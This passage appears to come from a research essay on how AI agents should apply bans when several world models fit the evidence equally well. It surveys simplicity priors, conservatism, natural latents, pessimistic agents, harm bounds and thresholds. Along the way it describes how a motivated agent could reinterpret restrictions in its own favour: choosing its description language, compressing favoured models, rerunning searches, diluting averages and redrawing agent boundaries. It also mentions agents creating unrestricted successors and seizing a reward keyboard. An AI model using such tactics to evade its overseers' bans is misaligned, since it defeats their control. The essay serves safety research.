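Many designs do not meet those conditions. A filter that blocks a list of acts contains no information about why they are on the list. Hudson's penalty likewise depends only on whether an act belongs to the forbidden set. Designers also add restrictions partly because they do not trust an agent's goal to include everything they care about. If they could rely on the agent to care about supervision, they would have less need for the ban.

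A rule's purpose may also depend on hidden structure. Forbidding an agent to kill someone who would otherwise live is meant to keep its actions from causing such deaths. An agent that sincerely cares about this still cannot tell whether the treatment is harmless or kills half of the patients. It has a reason to be cautious, but it cannot work out which model is correct from the rule's purpose.

Agents built on language models are harder to classify. They can often explain what a rule is for, and some may take that purpose into account when they act. But in the UK replays of the 2026 incident, several models said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, and often attacked anyway. So an agent's ability to state the purpose of a restriction is weak evidence that the purpose will guide its choice between world models.

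## Tie-breaking rules that pick one model

If designers can't count on an agent to respect a restriction's purpose, they can give it a fixed rule for choosing between tied models. Scientists already rely on several such rules. They prefer simple theories, avoid changing their views more than the evidence warrants, and look for categories that follow real divisions in the world. Any of these rules would stop the program with the linked process from choosing a model for what it gains, as long as the program couldn't influence the rule's inputs. But a rule that ignores gain may also fail to consider whether the choice causes harm.

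### Simplicity

Given models written in the same language, a simplicity rule picks the one with the shortest description. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, turned this preference into a prior probability. If a model's shortest description takes $K$ bits, its weight is proportional to $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Take the two treatment models from earlier. Suppose Model 1, in which the treatment does nothing, takes 1,000 bits, and Model 2, in which it kills half of the patients and saves the other half, takes 1,003. The odds are then

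$$\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}=\frac{2^{-1000}}{2^{-1003}}=2^3=8$$

Because the models are equivalent, no observation can change these odds. The agent adopts Model 1, which permits the treatment. The agent's weights still give Model 2 a one-in-nine chance of being correct, but a rule that picks a single model discards this information. Averaging over the models with the same weights would keep it. The calculation does not take into account what happens to the patients. If Model 2 had been three bits shorter than Model 1, the same rule would have forbidden the treatment.

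The usual argument for Solomonoff's weights is that they lead to good predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the guarantee that a predictor that mixes many hypotheses, giving one of them weight $w$, loses at most $-\log w$ more than that hypothesis would have lost alone, however long the data. This holds for any positive weights, so Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short descriptions adds anything. The doubt is even stronger for equivalent models, because any split of the weight between them gives exactly the same predictions. Success at prediction therefore can't justify weighting two such models 8 to 1 rather than 1 to 8.

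Trained networks seem to be biased toward simplicity. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who drew a network's weights at random and found that it computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones. They used a standard compression algorithm to measure the complexity of the function from inputs to outputs, which is the same for equivalent models because they make the same predictions. The experiment therefore doesn't show which hidden structure a network will be biased toward.

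### Choosing the language

Model 1 looks simpler because its equation is $Y=U$, while Model 2's is $Y=X\oplus U$. But a language could lack a basic word for the trait $U$ and instead have a word $V$ for whether the trait and the treatment differ, so that $V=X\oplus U$. In that language Model 2 looks simpler, because its equation is $Y=V$, while Model 1's is $Y=X\oplus V$. People who grew up with that language could find ours as perverse as we find theirs, because they would have to define $U$ as $X\oplus V$.

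A result called the invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. Any general-purpose language can run descriptions written in another once it has an interpreter for it. For two languages $L$ and $L'$ there is therefore a constant $c$ such that, for every model $M$,

$$|K_L(M)-K_{L'}(M)|\le c$$

This is reassuring when one model is a million bits shorter than another. But a constant of 2 is enough to reverse a three-bit lead, because the lengths could change from 1,000 and 1,003 to 1,002 and 1,001. An interpreter for a practical programming language takes far more than two bits.

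Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that choosing the right language can give any finite set of hypotheses any relative weights, even after any finite amount of data. No language is simplest in itself, either. Each language is the shortest when measured in its own terms, because every other language needs an interpreter.

Defenders of the approach reply that the choice of language matters only for short sequences of data. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that predictions depend less and less on the language as data accumulate, and that putting existing scientific knowledge at the start of the sequence speeds this up. But no data, including scientific knowledge, can shrink one model's three-bit lead over an equivalent model. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, raises a problem that applies even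 when data do distinguish the models. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's weights exactly, so real systems have to approximate them, and two approximations might not converge on the same predictions.

The choice of language can also control what an agent does. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical universal agent, with rewards between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then choose a language in which this environment has a very short description. With their parameter $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, the agent starts out about 91% sure that departing from the policy would end all reward. It therefore expects at most 0.09 from departing, and follows the policy whenever it expects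 more than 0.1 from doing so. While it follows the policy, it sees no evidence against the threat, so its belief never weakens.

A single act of disobedience would test this belief, so the threatening environment is not strictly equivalent to the ordinary one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that deliberate exploration can help in such cases, for example if the agent sometimes acts on a randomly drawn model. Exploration can't help an agent choose between models that no experiment distinguishes.

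Leike and Hutter consider their rigged languages unnatural, but they don't define a natural one. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen language and some reference language wouldn't always exclude the rigged ones. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rigged language needs only four extra bits to run the reference language. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it is also short if the policy is something like "do nothing". Somebody would still have to choose the reference language.

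### How an agent could steer simplicity

The difference between a sequence's complexity per symbol in two languages shrinks to nothing as the sequence grows, provided designers fix the languages first. If somebody picks the languages after seeing a particular sequence, Sterkenburg points out, the difference "can be literally anything". The same problem arises when an agent decides how to write down its models after it meets a tie.

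The agent may be able to change its language indirectly, by adding to its library. The length of a Python program depends on which functions it can import, and an agent that writes its own world model in Python, like the ARC-AGI-3 agent, can also write its own library. If it adds a function for "a process on another machine that is part of me", every model that uses the idea gets shorter. Even if the library is fixed in advance, the agent can still favor one model by working harder to shorten it. No general procedure finds the shortest description of a model, so the agent compares the shortest descriptions it has found. If the strict model starts out three bits shorter, the agent could spend an hour compressing the permissive model and only a minute on the strict one, and saving four bits on the permissive model would make it the shorter of the two.

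Designers could close these gaps by fixing the language and library beforehand and having a separate program do the compressing. Simplicity would then guard against motivated selection, because the agent's gain would not affect the result, but the choice would still be no safer for the patients than a random one.

### Keeping the old model

An agent that already had a model before the tie arose can use a different rule. It keeps the old model if the evidence allows, and otherwise switches to the rival that requires the least change. Quine thought that people revise their beliefs in roughly this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the principle conservatism, meaning that we make as few changes as possible and make them to the least central beliefs. For example, someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none will sooner change her mind about the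 street than about what bricks look like.

Conservatism favors the smallest revision, and in an exact tie no prediction has failed, so an agent keeps the model it already has. Its best feature is that a program that has always counted a linked process as another agent would never have a reason to stop, however much it stood to gain by stopping. But conservatism protects a permissive model just as well, and the order in which an agent learned its models may be an accident of training.

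A motivated agent could wait for a prediction to fail and then make the change it wants along with the needed correction. Suppose the packet count on the link doesn't match the program's prediction. The program could correct its model of the traffic and redraw the boundary of an agent in the same revision. Conservatism should rule out the second change as unnecessary, but that requires a way to count changes, and the count, like simplicity, depends on the language. Moving to the one-agent model may be a single change in a language with a word for "linked system" and dozens of changes in another.

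It is also unclear what makes a belief central. On the encyclopedia's reading of Quine, calling a belief central seems to mean only that we are unwilling to give it up. If an agent's willingness to revise its beliefs depends on what it would gain, its goal also determines which beliefs are central. Since Quine's principles of revision can themselves be revised, an agent could adopt the permissive model together with a principle under which that model is acceptable.

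### Translating the old verdicts

Agents sometimes have to change their models, and when they do, they can keep at most the verdicts they reached using the old one. De Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal from one model to another, and it also works for prohibitions.

Each model in his method has a finite list of hidden states. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

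The method looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over old states. It also looks for a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. With good maps, each model can simulate the other. One can translate a new state into the old model, work out the effect of an act there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly:

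$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\approx T_1^x,\qquad A_0\phi\approx A_1$$

The same should hold when the models are swapped. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. A computer starts from random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total mismatch. Once it has a good map, the value of a new state is the average of the old states' values, weighted by $\phi$.

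To translate a prohibition, let $F_0(s)$ be 1 if the old model forbids state $s$ and 0 if it does not. The new verdict is

$$F_1(s')=\sum_s\phi(s\mid s')\,F_0(s)$$

De Blanc tested the method on the corridor that turns out to have five positions instead of four. Each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. New positions 2 and 4 map to old positions 2 and 3. The middle position maps to old position 2 with probability 0.503 and to old position 3 with probability 0.496.

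Suppose a rule forbade old position 2. The translated rule clearly forbids new position 2 and clearly permits new position 4, but it gives the middle position a score of 0.503. The old model had no middle position, so the original rule didn't cover it. If designers forbid everything that scores above one half, the agent must avoid the middle. If the original rule had forbidden old position 3 instead, the middle would score 0.496 and the agent could stand there. The corridor is symmetrical, so this difference comes only from small errors in the search.

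The search is also easy to steer. De Blanc's program found several different solutions that no small change could improve, and he kept the best of ten runs. An agent could keep running the search until it found a map that permitted the action it wanted to take and scored almost as well as the best. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

If the one-agent and two-agent models of the linked processes have the same states and probabilities, a perfect map matches every state with itself, so all the old verdicts carry over and the program gains nothing by renaming things. A perfect map also exists between the treatment models if each step brings a new patient, since the method can match patients by treatment and outcome. But an agent that began with Model 1 would still believe that the treatment never kills, and one that began with Model 2 would still believe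 the opposite.

### Testing new definitions on old cases

A stricter proposal lets an agent redefine a category only when the new definition reproduces the old verdicts. Until then, the agent may use any model it likes for prediction, but it applies the restriction with its old categories. The test checks a proposed definition against a record of past cases and accepts or rejects it. It would catch a program that tried to define "agent" to exclude all software, because the definition would fail on the first ordinary case of two independent programs.

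The record doesn't include cases that the old model never classified. Ten kinds of such cases can be classified in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways, and a definition can pass the test whichever way it classifies them. When every recorded agent had its own machine and its own task, the linked process is one of these unclassified cases.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine. An honest system would report its own best guess about everything, while another system might give whatever answer the developers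 would judge to be true. The two agree wherever the developers judge correctly. The proof doesn't show that training will usually produce the second system, but it does show why a perfect record on old cases is weak evidence about cases that nobody has checked.

Keeping old verdicts can also preserve old mistakes. A medical agent that learned from eighteenth-century doctors would classify bloodletting as treatment. Under this test, it could never adopt a definition of harm that included bloodletting, even if its new model accurately predicted the resulting deaths.

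An agent that knew about the test could influence the result by choosing not to classify some cases. If recorded classifications bind the agent, it does better to wait to classify borderline cases it could benefit from until it needs them.

### Natural properties

Neither simplicity nor conservatism provides a principled way to decide which categories to start from. The philosopher David Lewis, whose view of laws Chen uses in one of his procedures, held that some properties are more natural than others. Being an electron is more natural than being "an electron or a sandwich", because all electrons really resemble one another, while things that share only the second property need not. Lewis counted the basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, as perfectly natural. He considered other properties less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the basic ones.

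Lewis used this idea to fix the language for measuring simplicity. Without a fixed language, someone could invent a property that everything has exactly when a theory is true, and then state even a complicated theory in one short sentence, "everything has this property". Lewis ruled this out by requiring that theories use words for perfectly natural properties. If the trait $U$ in the treatment models is a gene, his requirement also counts against the language with $V$, because a gene is more natural than a mismatch between a gene and a prescription. That would restore Model 1's lead and the permission to treat.

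He also applied naturalness to the meanings of words. He thought that when two interpretations fit people's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the more natural property. This rule would pick one of the two readings of "another agent", even for cases nobody had considered.

This rule is hard to apply. Nobody has defined "agent" in terms of mass and charge, on either reading, so there are no definitions to compare. Experiments can't measure naturalness either, because redrawing a category doesn't change any predictions. The program could say that a system with shared memory is the more natural unit and its operators could say that a single process is, but neither could show that the other was wrong.

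### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose a calculable test of naturalness for latents, the hidden variables that a model uses to explain observations. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latents to explain them. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers.

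Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation, which requires a latent $\Lambda$ to account for everything that connects the two sets of observations:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\Lambda)=P(x_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Alice's latent must also satisfy redundancy, which means that one can work it out from either set alone:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets them. We can estimate the temperature from any sizeable region of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the detailed motion in one region barely helps us predict the motion in a distant one.

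These conditions are enough to guarantee translation. Both $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveal Alice's latent, so it is information they share, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially accounts for the connection between them. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each set of observations alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

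Suppose the operators can tell from either machine's log whether the second process is running, and that this variable accounts for everything the two logs have in common. The variable is then a natural latent, and every model that explains the connection between the logs must contain it in some form. If the operators wrote their ban with this variable in mind, they can find it again in the one-agent model, whatever name it has there. But the theorem doesn't determine whether a running second process counts as another agent, which is where the two models differ.

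Natural latents might still show which unit is the better candidate for an agent, but the result depends on how the observations are divided. Suppose the contents of the shared memory change every minute, while each machine's own task queue stays the same all day. If we compare the two machines' logs from the same minute, the natural latent is the shared memory, which suggests one agent spanning both machines. If we compare one machine's morning log with its afternoon log, the natural latent is that machine's own queue, which suggests two agents. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations, but a motivated agent would choose the division that suited it.

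Most real examples satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the errors can fall on borderline cases, so a category can look almost perfectly natural on average and still leave disputed cases unsettled. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the exercise. That person can nearly always infer the first result from the second batch, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are almost fair, where it is close to one bit, the same as for a fair coin flip.

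Sometimes there is no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. In the treatment models, a coin toss decides who is treated, and treatment and outcome are independent, so the only natural latent between them is a constant. The hidden trait, on which the ban depends, doesn't qualify. When the conditions fail, a particular pair of models may still translate into each other, but this isn't guaranteed.

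Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to models with many latents. *Condensation and relevance* explains that both theories start from agreement about a few observables, such as instrument readings, and try to derive shared abstract concepts. Eisenstat scores a model by comparing, for each group of observations, the information in the latents that affect the group with the information in the group itself. According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, a perfect score requires, among other things, that each observation on its own reveal every latent that affects it. If two models score perfectly, each concept in one, taken together with the broader concepts above it, matches its counterpart in the other.

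When the scores are less than perfect, some of the information about a concept is spread across its neighbours, so recovering the concept requires a somewhat larger group of concepts from the other model. An agent in one model might then correspond to a process plus part of its network in the other. The theory can measure how much information the two descriptions share, but it doesn't determine whether a ban on creating agents covers that combination.

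## Rules that consult every surviving model

An agent doesn't have to pick one model from a tie. It can keep every model that fits the evidence and combine their verdicts on each act. In the treatment case, simplicity gave a weight of 8/9 to the harmless Model 1 and 1/9 to Model 2, in which the treatment kills half of the patients. Suppose the agent gains 4 units for each treatment, say as a fee, and loses 100 for each forbidden death. Averaged over the two models, one treatment is worth

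$$4-100\times\tfrac19\times\tfrac12\approx-1.56$$

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent refrains. If the penalty were 60, the average would be +0.67 and the agent would treat. The decision changes at a penalty of 72.

A worst-case rule scores each act by its lowest value under any surviving model. Model 2 gives the treatment its lowest value, −46 with a penalty of 100 and −26 with a penalty of 60, so the agent refrains in both cases. The last column of the table shows the results if Model 2 has the shorter description and therefore the larger weight.

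| Rule | Penalty 100 | Penalty 60 | Penalty 60, weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model that permits the most gain | Treats | Treats | Treats |
| Use the simplest model | Treats | Treats | Refrains |
| Average over the models | Refrains | Treats | Refrains |
| Assume the worst model | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |

The agent's gain also counts under averaging, but only as part of the act's value. It can't change the one-in-nine chance that the agent gives to Model 2, but it can still outweigh that chance. At a penalty of 100, raising the fee from 4 to 6 would make the agent treat. To rule that out, a designer who relies on averaging here needs a penalty more than 18 times the largest possible gain. Under the worst-case rule, a penalty more than twice that gain is enough.

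### Pessimism over plausible models

Real agents may hold a great many models, some of them far-fetched, and a worst case over all of them could block every act. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, therefore limit the list. Their agent ranks its world models by current probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among the models in this set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$:

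$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_M^\pi(h)$$

Here $V_M^\pi(h)$ is the future reward that model $M$ predicts for policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less. If the value also included the penalty for forbidden deaths, whether the agent treats would depend on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.8$, Model 1 alone would cover enough probability, so the agent would consult only Model 1 and treat. With $\beta=0.95$, it would consult both models and refrain.

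Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The mentor sometimes chooses an act for the agent, and always does so when every act has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $M_E$ be a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If $w(M_E)$ is the prior probability of that model, then with probability at least

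$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(M_E)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ before the mentor has. If $w(M_E)$ is 0.001, setting $\beta$ to 0.99999 gives a guarantee of 99%, while setting it to 0.99 guarantees nothing.

The proof relies on $M_E$ and the true model making the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no observation before then shifts the odds between them. If $\beta$ is high enough, $M_E$ stays in the set and makes $E$ look worthless. The agent then avoids $E$, even though its observations favor neither model over the other.

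The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that real rewards never fall to zero, and that a computation within set limits can determine from the record of acts and observations whether $E$ has happened. "Start a process on a second machine" meets the last condition, but "create another agent" doesn't, because it depends on hidden structure. The program may not need the category of "agent", however, because the theorem covers starting a linked process, whatever the act is called, until the program's mentor has started one.

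Cohen and Hutter also give an informal example of two models that fit the same history. In one, the agent's reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard in Oxford, and in the other it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent would leave it alone, because the second model predicts little reward for seizing it.

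Averaging can produce much the same caution. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let the agent believe that rewards could fall as low as $-L$, although real rewards stay between 0 and 1. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to a permanent fall to $-L$, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls to $-1$, so with $L=1{,}000$, a $p$ of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover.

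Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they prove a rate of learning: over the first $T$ steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. They also prove that the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor does if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit in the description of the event therefore doubles the penalty needed. No computer can run this agent exactly, and it avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might create a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor who took control of the original might be powerless to stop.

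### Bounds on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the probability that a proposed act does harm, so that a guardrail can reject the act if the bound is too high. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data, one of which is correct. A majority vote goes wrong if the member with the correct theory is outvoted. The committee's highest harm estimate can't be below the true probability, since one member's theory is correct, but it may come from a very implausible theory.

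Their simpler bound assumes the observations are independent samples from a fixed source. It multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then takes the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate. In the treatment case, the products are 0 and 1/18, so the guardrail uses Model 2's estimate of one half.

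The proof requires every theory to make different predictions about the data, and tied models violate that condition. Suppose theory A has a weight of 0.9 and gives an act a 20% chance of harm, while an equivalent theory B has a weight of 0.1 and gives it a 100% chance. Multiplying weight by chance of harm yields 0.18 for A and 0.10 for B, so the rule returns A's estimate of 20%, and more data will not correct it if B is true.

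Their other bound allows for equivalent theories and for observations that depend on one another. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is an upper bound at every step. If Model 2 is true, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/9\approx0.0056$.

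They apply this to a tie that resembles the ban on log entries. In one theory a signal means that harm has occurred, and in another it means only that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the odds between the theories never change. The cautious bound very probably keeps both theories, so if the first counts tampering with the record as harm, an agent can avoid even a single act of tampering.

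Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten options and up to 25 rounds. The agent sought high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit made the machine explode. With a strict limit on predicted harm, a guardrail that averaged over theories prevented every explosion, but with looser limits explosions were frequent. The cautious guardrail rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was close to 0 and almost nothing when it was close to 1. At values in between, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem.

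### Sets of probabilities without weights

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose every model is too simple to describe the real world completely. A hypothesis assigns each act a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected reward under the worst distribution in that act's set.

In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains why averaging over the set would not work. Suppose an agent sees a 0 or a 1 each day and has several hypotheses about the even-numbered days but none about the odd ones. If it treats the odd days as coin tosses and they follow some other pattern, it may fail to learn even the pattern of the even days. A set that allows anything on the odd days still contains the truth, so the agent gets at least the reward it expected in the worst case.

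Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for learning with such hypotheses. At least one hypothesis on the learner's list must be a correct partial description of the world. For one family of problems, the learner's total shortfall from the best worst-case reward under that hypothesis grows only like the square root of the number of rounds. If several hypotheses are true, the learner does about as well as the best worst-case reward under the most favourable of them. Their algorithm may be too slow to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast algorithm with the same rate for a special case, but they also showed that several small generalisations of that case are NP-hard, so those probably have no fast algorithm.

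*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reward agents lose through this caution. The agents chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better machine occasionally cost the player 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case without assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

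When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically lost 9.6 units compared with perfect knowledge, the same as an ordinary Bayesian agent with the right prior. A Bayesian agent that began 99% sure the world was safe typically lost 610 units and hit the catastrophe in 65% of runs, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 units, while a Bayesian agent with the right prior lost 0.4. Refusing to assign weights therefore protects against a bad prior but can lose more than using a good one.

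### What carries over to exact ties

Cohen and Hutter calculate value from rewards that the agent receives, and Appel and Kosoy calculate it from acts and observations. Empirically equivalent models agree about all of these, so taking the worst case over them changes nothing. To make the rule work for the treatment, designers would have to add a term that each model fills in for itself:

$$V_M(a)=Q(a)-\delta\,P_M(\text{forbidden outcome}\mid h,a)$$

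The agent can then take the worst case over $V_M$, as in the table. But the learning guarantees don't apply here, because they assume that the agent can observe or calculate its reward, and nobody can observe whether a patient who died would otherwise have lived. The cautious bound from Bengio and colleagues is more suitable, since each theory assigns a probability to harm and the data don't have to show whether harm occurred.

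That bound still assumes that one theory is true, which is doubtful for the linked processes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats unclear wording as another source of uncertainty. Its predictor should not confidently exclude the intended reading of a phrase unless the data do. A guardrail then blocks any act whose predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount.

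On this approach, the uncertainty is about what the operators meant by "another agent". But the guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner could infer from the available data. If the data don't show how the operators would classify a linked process, the guardrail could permit what they meant to ban even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

### The price of unanimity

A filter that permits an act only if every model permits it becomes stricter with each model it consults. If each of 20 models independently permits an act with probability 0.9, all of them do so only

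$$0.9^{20}\approx12\%$$

of the time. If the 20 are minor variants of four basic models, the figure rises to 66%. A majority vote would almost always permit the act, but it would also ignore a correct model in the minority.

Someone can also write a model just to block an act, by copying any model and relabeling the act as forbidden while leaving the predictions unchanged. No evidence can favor the original over the copy, so a worst-case rule over every conceivable equivalent model would forbid any act to which the category might apply. Designers therefore have to limit which models the rule consults, and a motivated agent will want to influence that limit. If it can drop Model 2, the worst-case value of a treatment rises from −46 to 4. It could call Model 2 too complicated, never think of it, or argue for a $\beta$ of 0.8.

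An agent can get around a rule that averages across models by adding permissive ones, but this doesn't work against a strict worst-case rule. Suppose every model on the list gets equal weight and the penalty is 100. With only Models 1 and 2, the treatment's average value is −21. If the agent adds 11 harmless variants of Model 1, the weight of Model 2 falls to 1/13, the average rises to +0.15, and the agent treats.

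*CIVeX* (2026) applies unanimity to agents built on language models. Before such an agent changes a database or restarts a service, a verifier checks that the estimated benefit, after allowing a margin for error, is not negative under any candidate causal diagram. If the true diagram is among the candidates, the method caps the chance that the agent both acts and does harm. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) gives a similar guarantee. If the benefits under each diagram are known, harm can occur only when the true diagram is no longer among the candidates.

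Both caps limit the rate of harm across all cases, including those in which the agent does nothing. If the agent acts in two cases out of a hundred and does harm in one of those two, the overall rate is 1%, although half of its actions were harmful. An agent that rarely acts can therefore meet a strict cap even if its actions are often harmful.

### When doing nothing is forbidden too

All these rules require the agent to have a safe fallback. In the treatment case, that was withholding the treatment. But suppose the rule also forbids letting a patient die when the treatment would save them. Under Model 2, the rule then forbids both options, because treating kills patients with the hidden trait and withholding lets those without it die, so a filter leaves the agent with no permitted act.

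Penalties still give an answer, though sometimes an uncomfortable one. If every forbidden death, whether by killing or letting die, carries a penalty of 100, the worst-case values are −46 for treating and −50 for withholding, so the agent treats, but only because of its fee. If designers lower the penalty for letting someone die to 60, the value of withholding rises to −30 and the agent withholds. The designers have to decide that killing is worse than letting die, because the worst-case rule can't rank the two.

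An agent can also ask a mentor for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent follows its ordinary algorithm in familiar states and asks for help elsewhere. This works only as well as the mentor, who may not know about the hidden trait either. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain. If every situation is far from what the agent already knows, it cannot safely find out where acting would be beneficial, and its losses grow in proportion to time. Abstaining can also violate the restriction if the restriction covers omissions.

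### Thresholds

A threshold rule permits an act if the chance that it breaks the restriction is below a set limit. Averaged over the two models, each treatment has a 1-in-18 chance (5.6%) of causing a forbidden death, so a 5% limit blocks the treatment and a 10% limit allows it. A larger fee doesn't change the result, which makes this rule closer to a true restriction than averaging with a penalty is. The rule also ignores far-fetched models unless their combined weight is enough to raise the chance to the limit.

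Small risks accumulate, however. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues calculate that an agent taking 25 acts, each with a 10% chance of killing it, has a 93% chance of dying. When models are tied, the risks are correlated, because a wrong model is wrong about every case. If the agent treats 25 patients, there is an 8/9 chance that the treatment kills nobody and a 1/9 chance that it kills about half of them. A limit on the risk of each act doesn't account for this, so designers would also need to limit how many acts may depend on the same unresolved question.

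*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) caps the share of people whom a treatment policy leaves worse off than no treatment would have. When the outcome is survival or death, this replaces the rule against killing anyone who would otherwise live with a limit on the rate of such deaths. The paper points out that treating a randomly chosen 5% of people trivially meets a 5% cap. The cap therefore limits total harm without protecting the patients in that 5%.

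*CORA* (2026) lets the user of a phone agent set a similar budget, for example that no more than 1% of its autonomous acts do harm on average. It picks a cut-off using past acts labelled safe or unsafe, and assumes that future acts come from the same mix. When models are exactly tied, no observation can show which label is right. If people supply labels anyway, the cut-off depends on how they classify borderline cases.

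### Reading ambiguity against the interested party

Under the contract law doctrine of *contra proferentem*, a court reads an unclear term against the party that drafted it. *CACI No. 320. Interpretation*, Justia's page on a California jury instruction, quotes a 1998 decision that applies the doctrine only if other rules of interpretation don't resolve the uncertainty, and with particular force to standard contracts that one side imposes. Wiki Law School's *Contracts/Contra proferentem* quotes a similar British rule for consumers, under which the meaning most favourable to the consumer prevails if a term could have different meanings.

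One argument for the doctrine is about incentives. In the law-review article *Flipping the Script*, Horton argues that firms have strong reasons to use ambiguity strategically and to keep confusing terms in their contracts, and that reading those terms against the firms counterbalances these incentives. A program that gains from an unclear ban has the same kind of incentive to leave it unclear.

Taken literally, the doctrine would favour the program, because its operators wrote the ban. But the program supplied the model that makes the ban unclear. In Missouri, according to vLex's *Section 2.20 Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016), the doctrine also applies to a party that adopted and submitted words it did not write. By analogy, if an agent adopts a model and uses it to apply a ban, any tie that the model leaves open would be resolved against the agent. The program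 would therefore have to treat the second of the linked processes as another agent.

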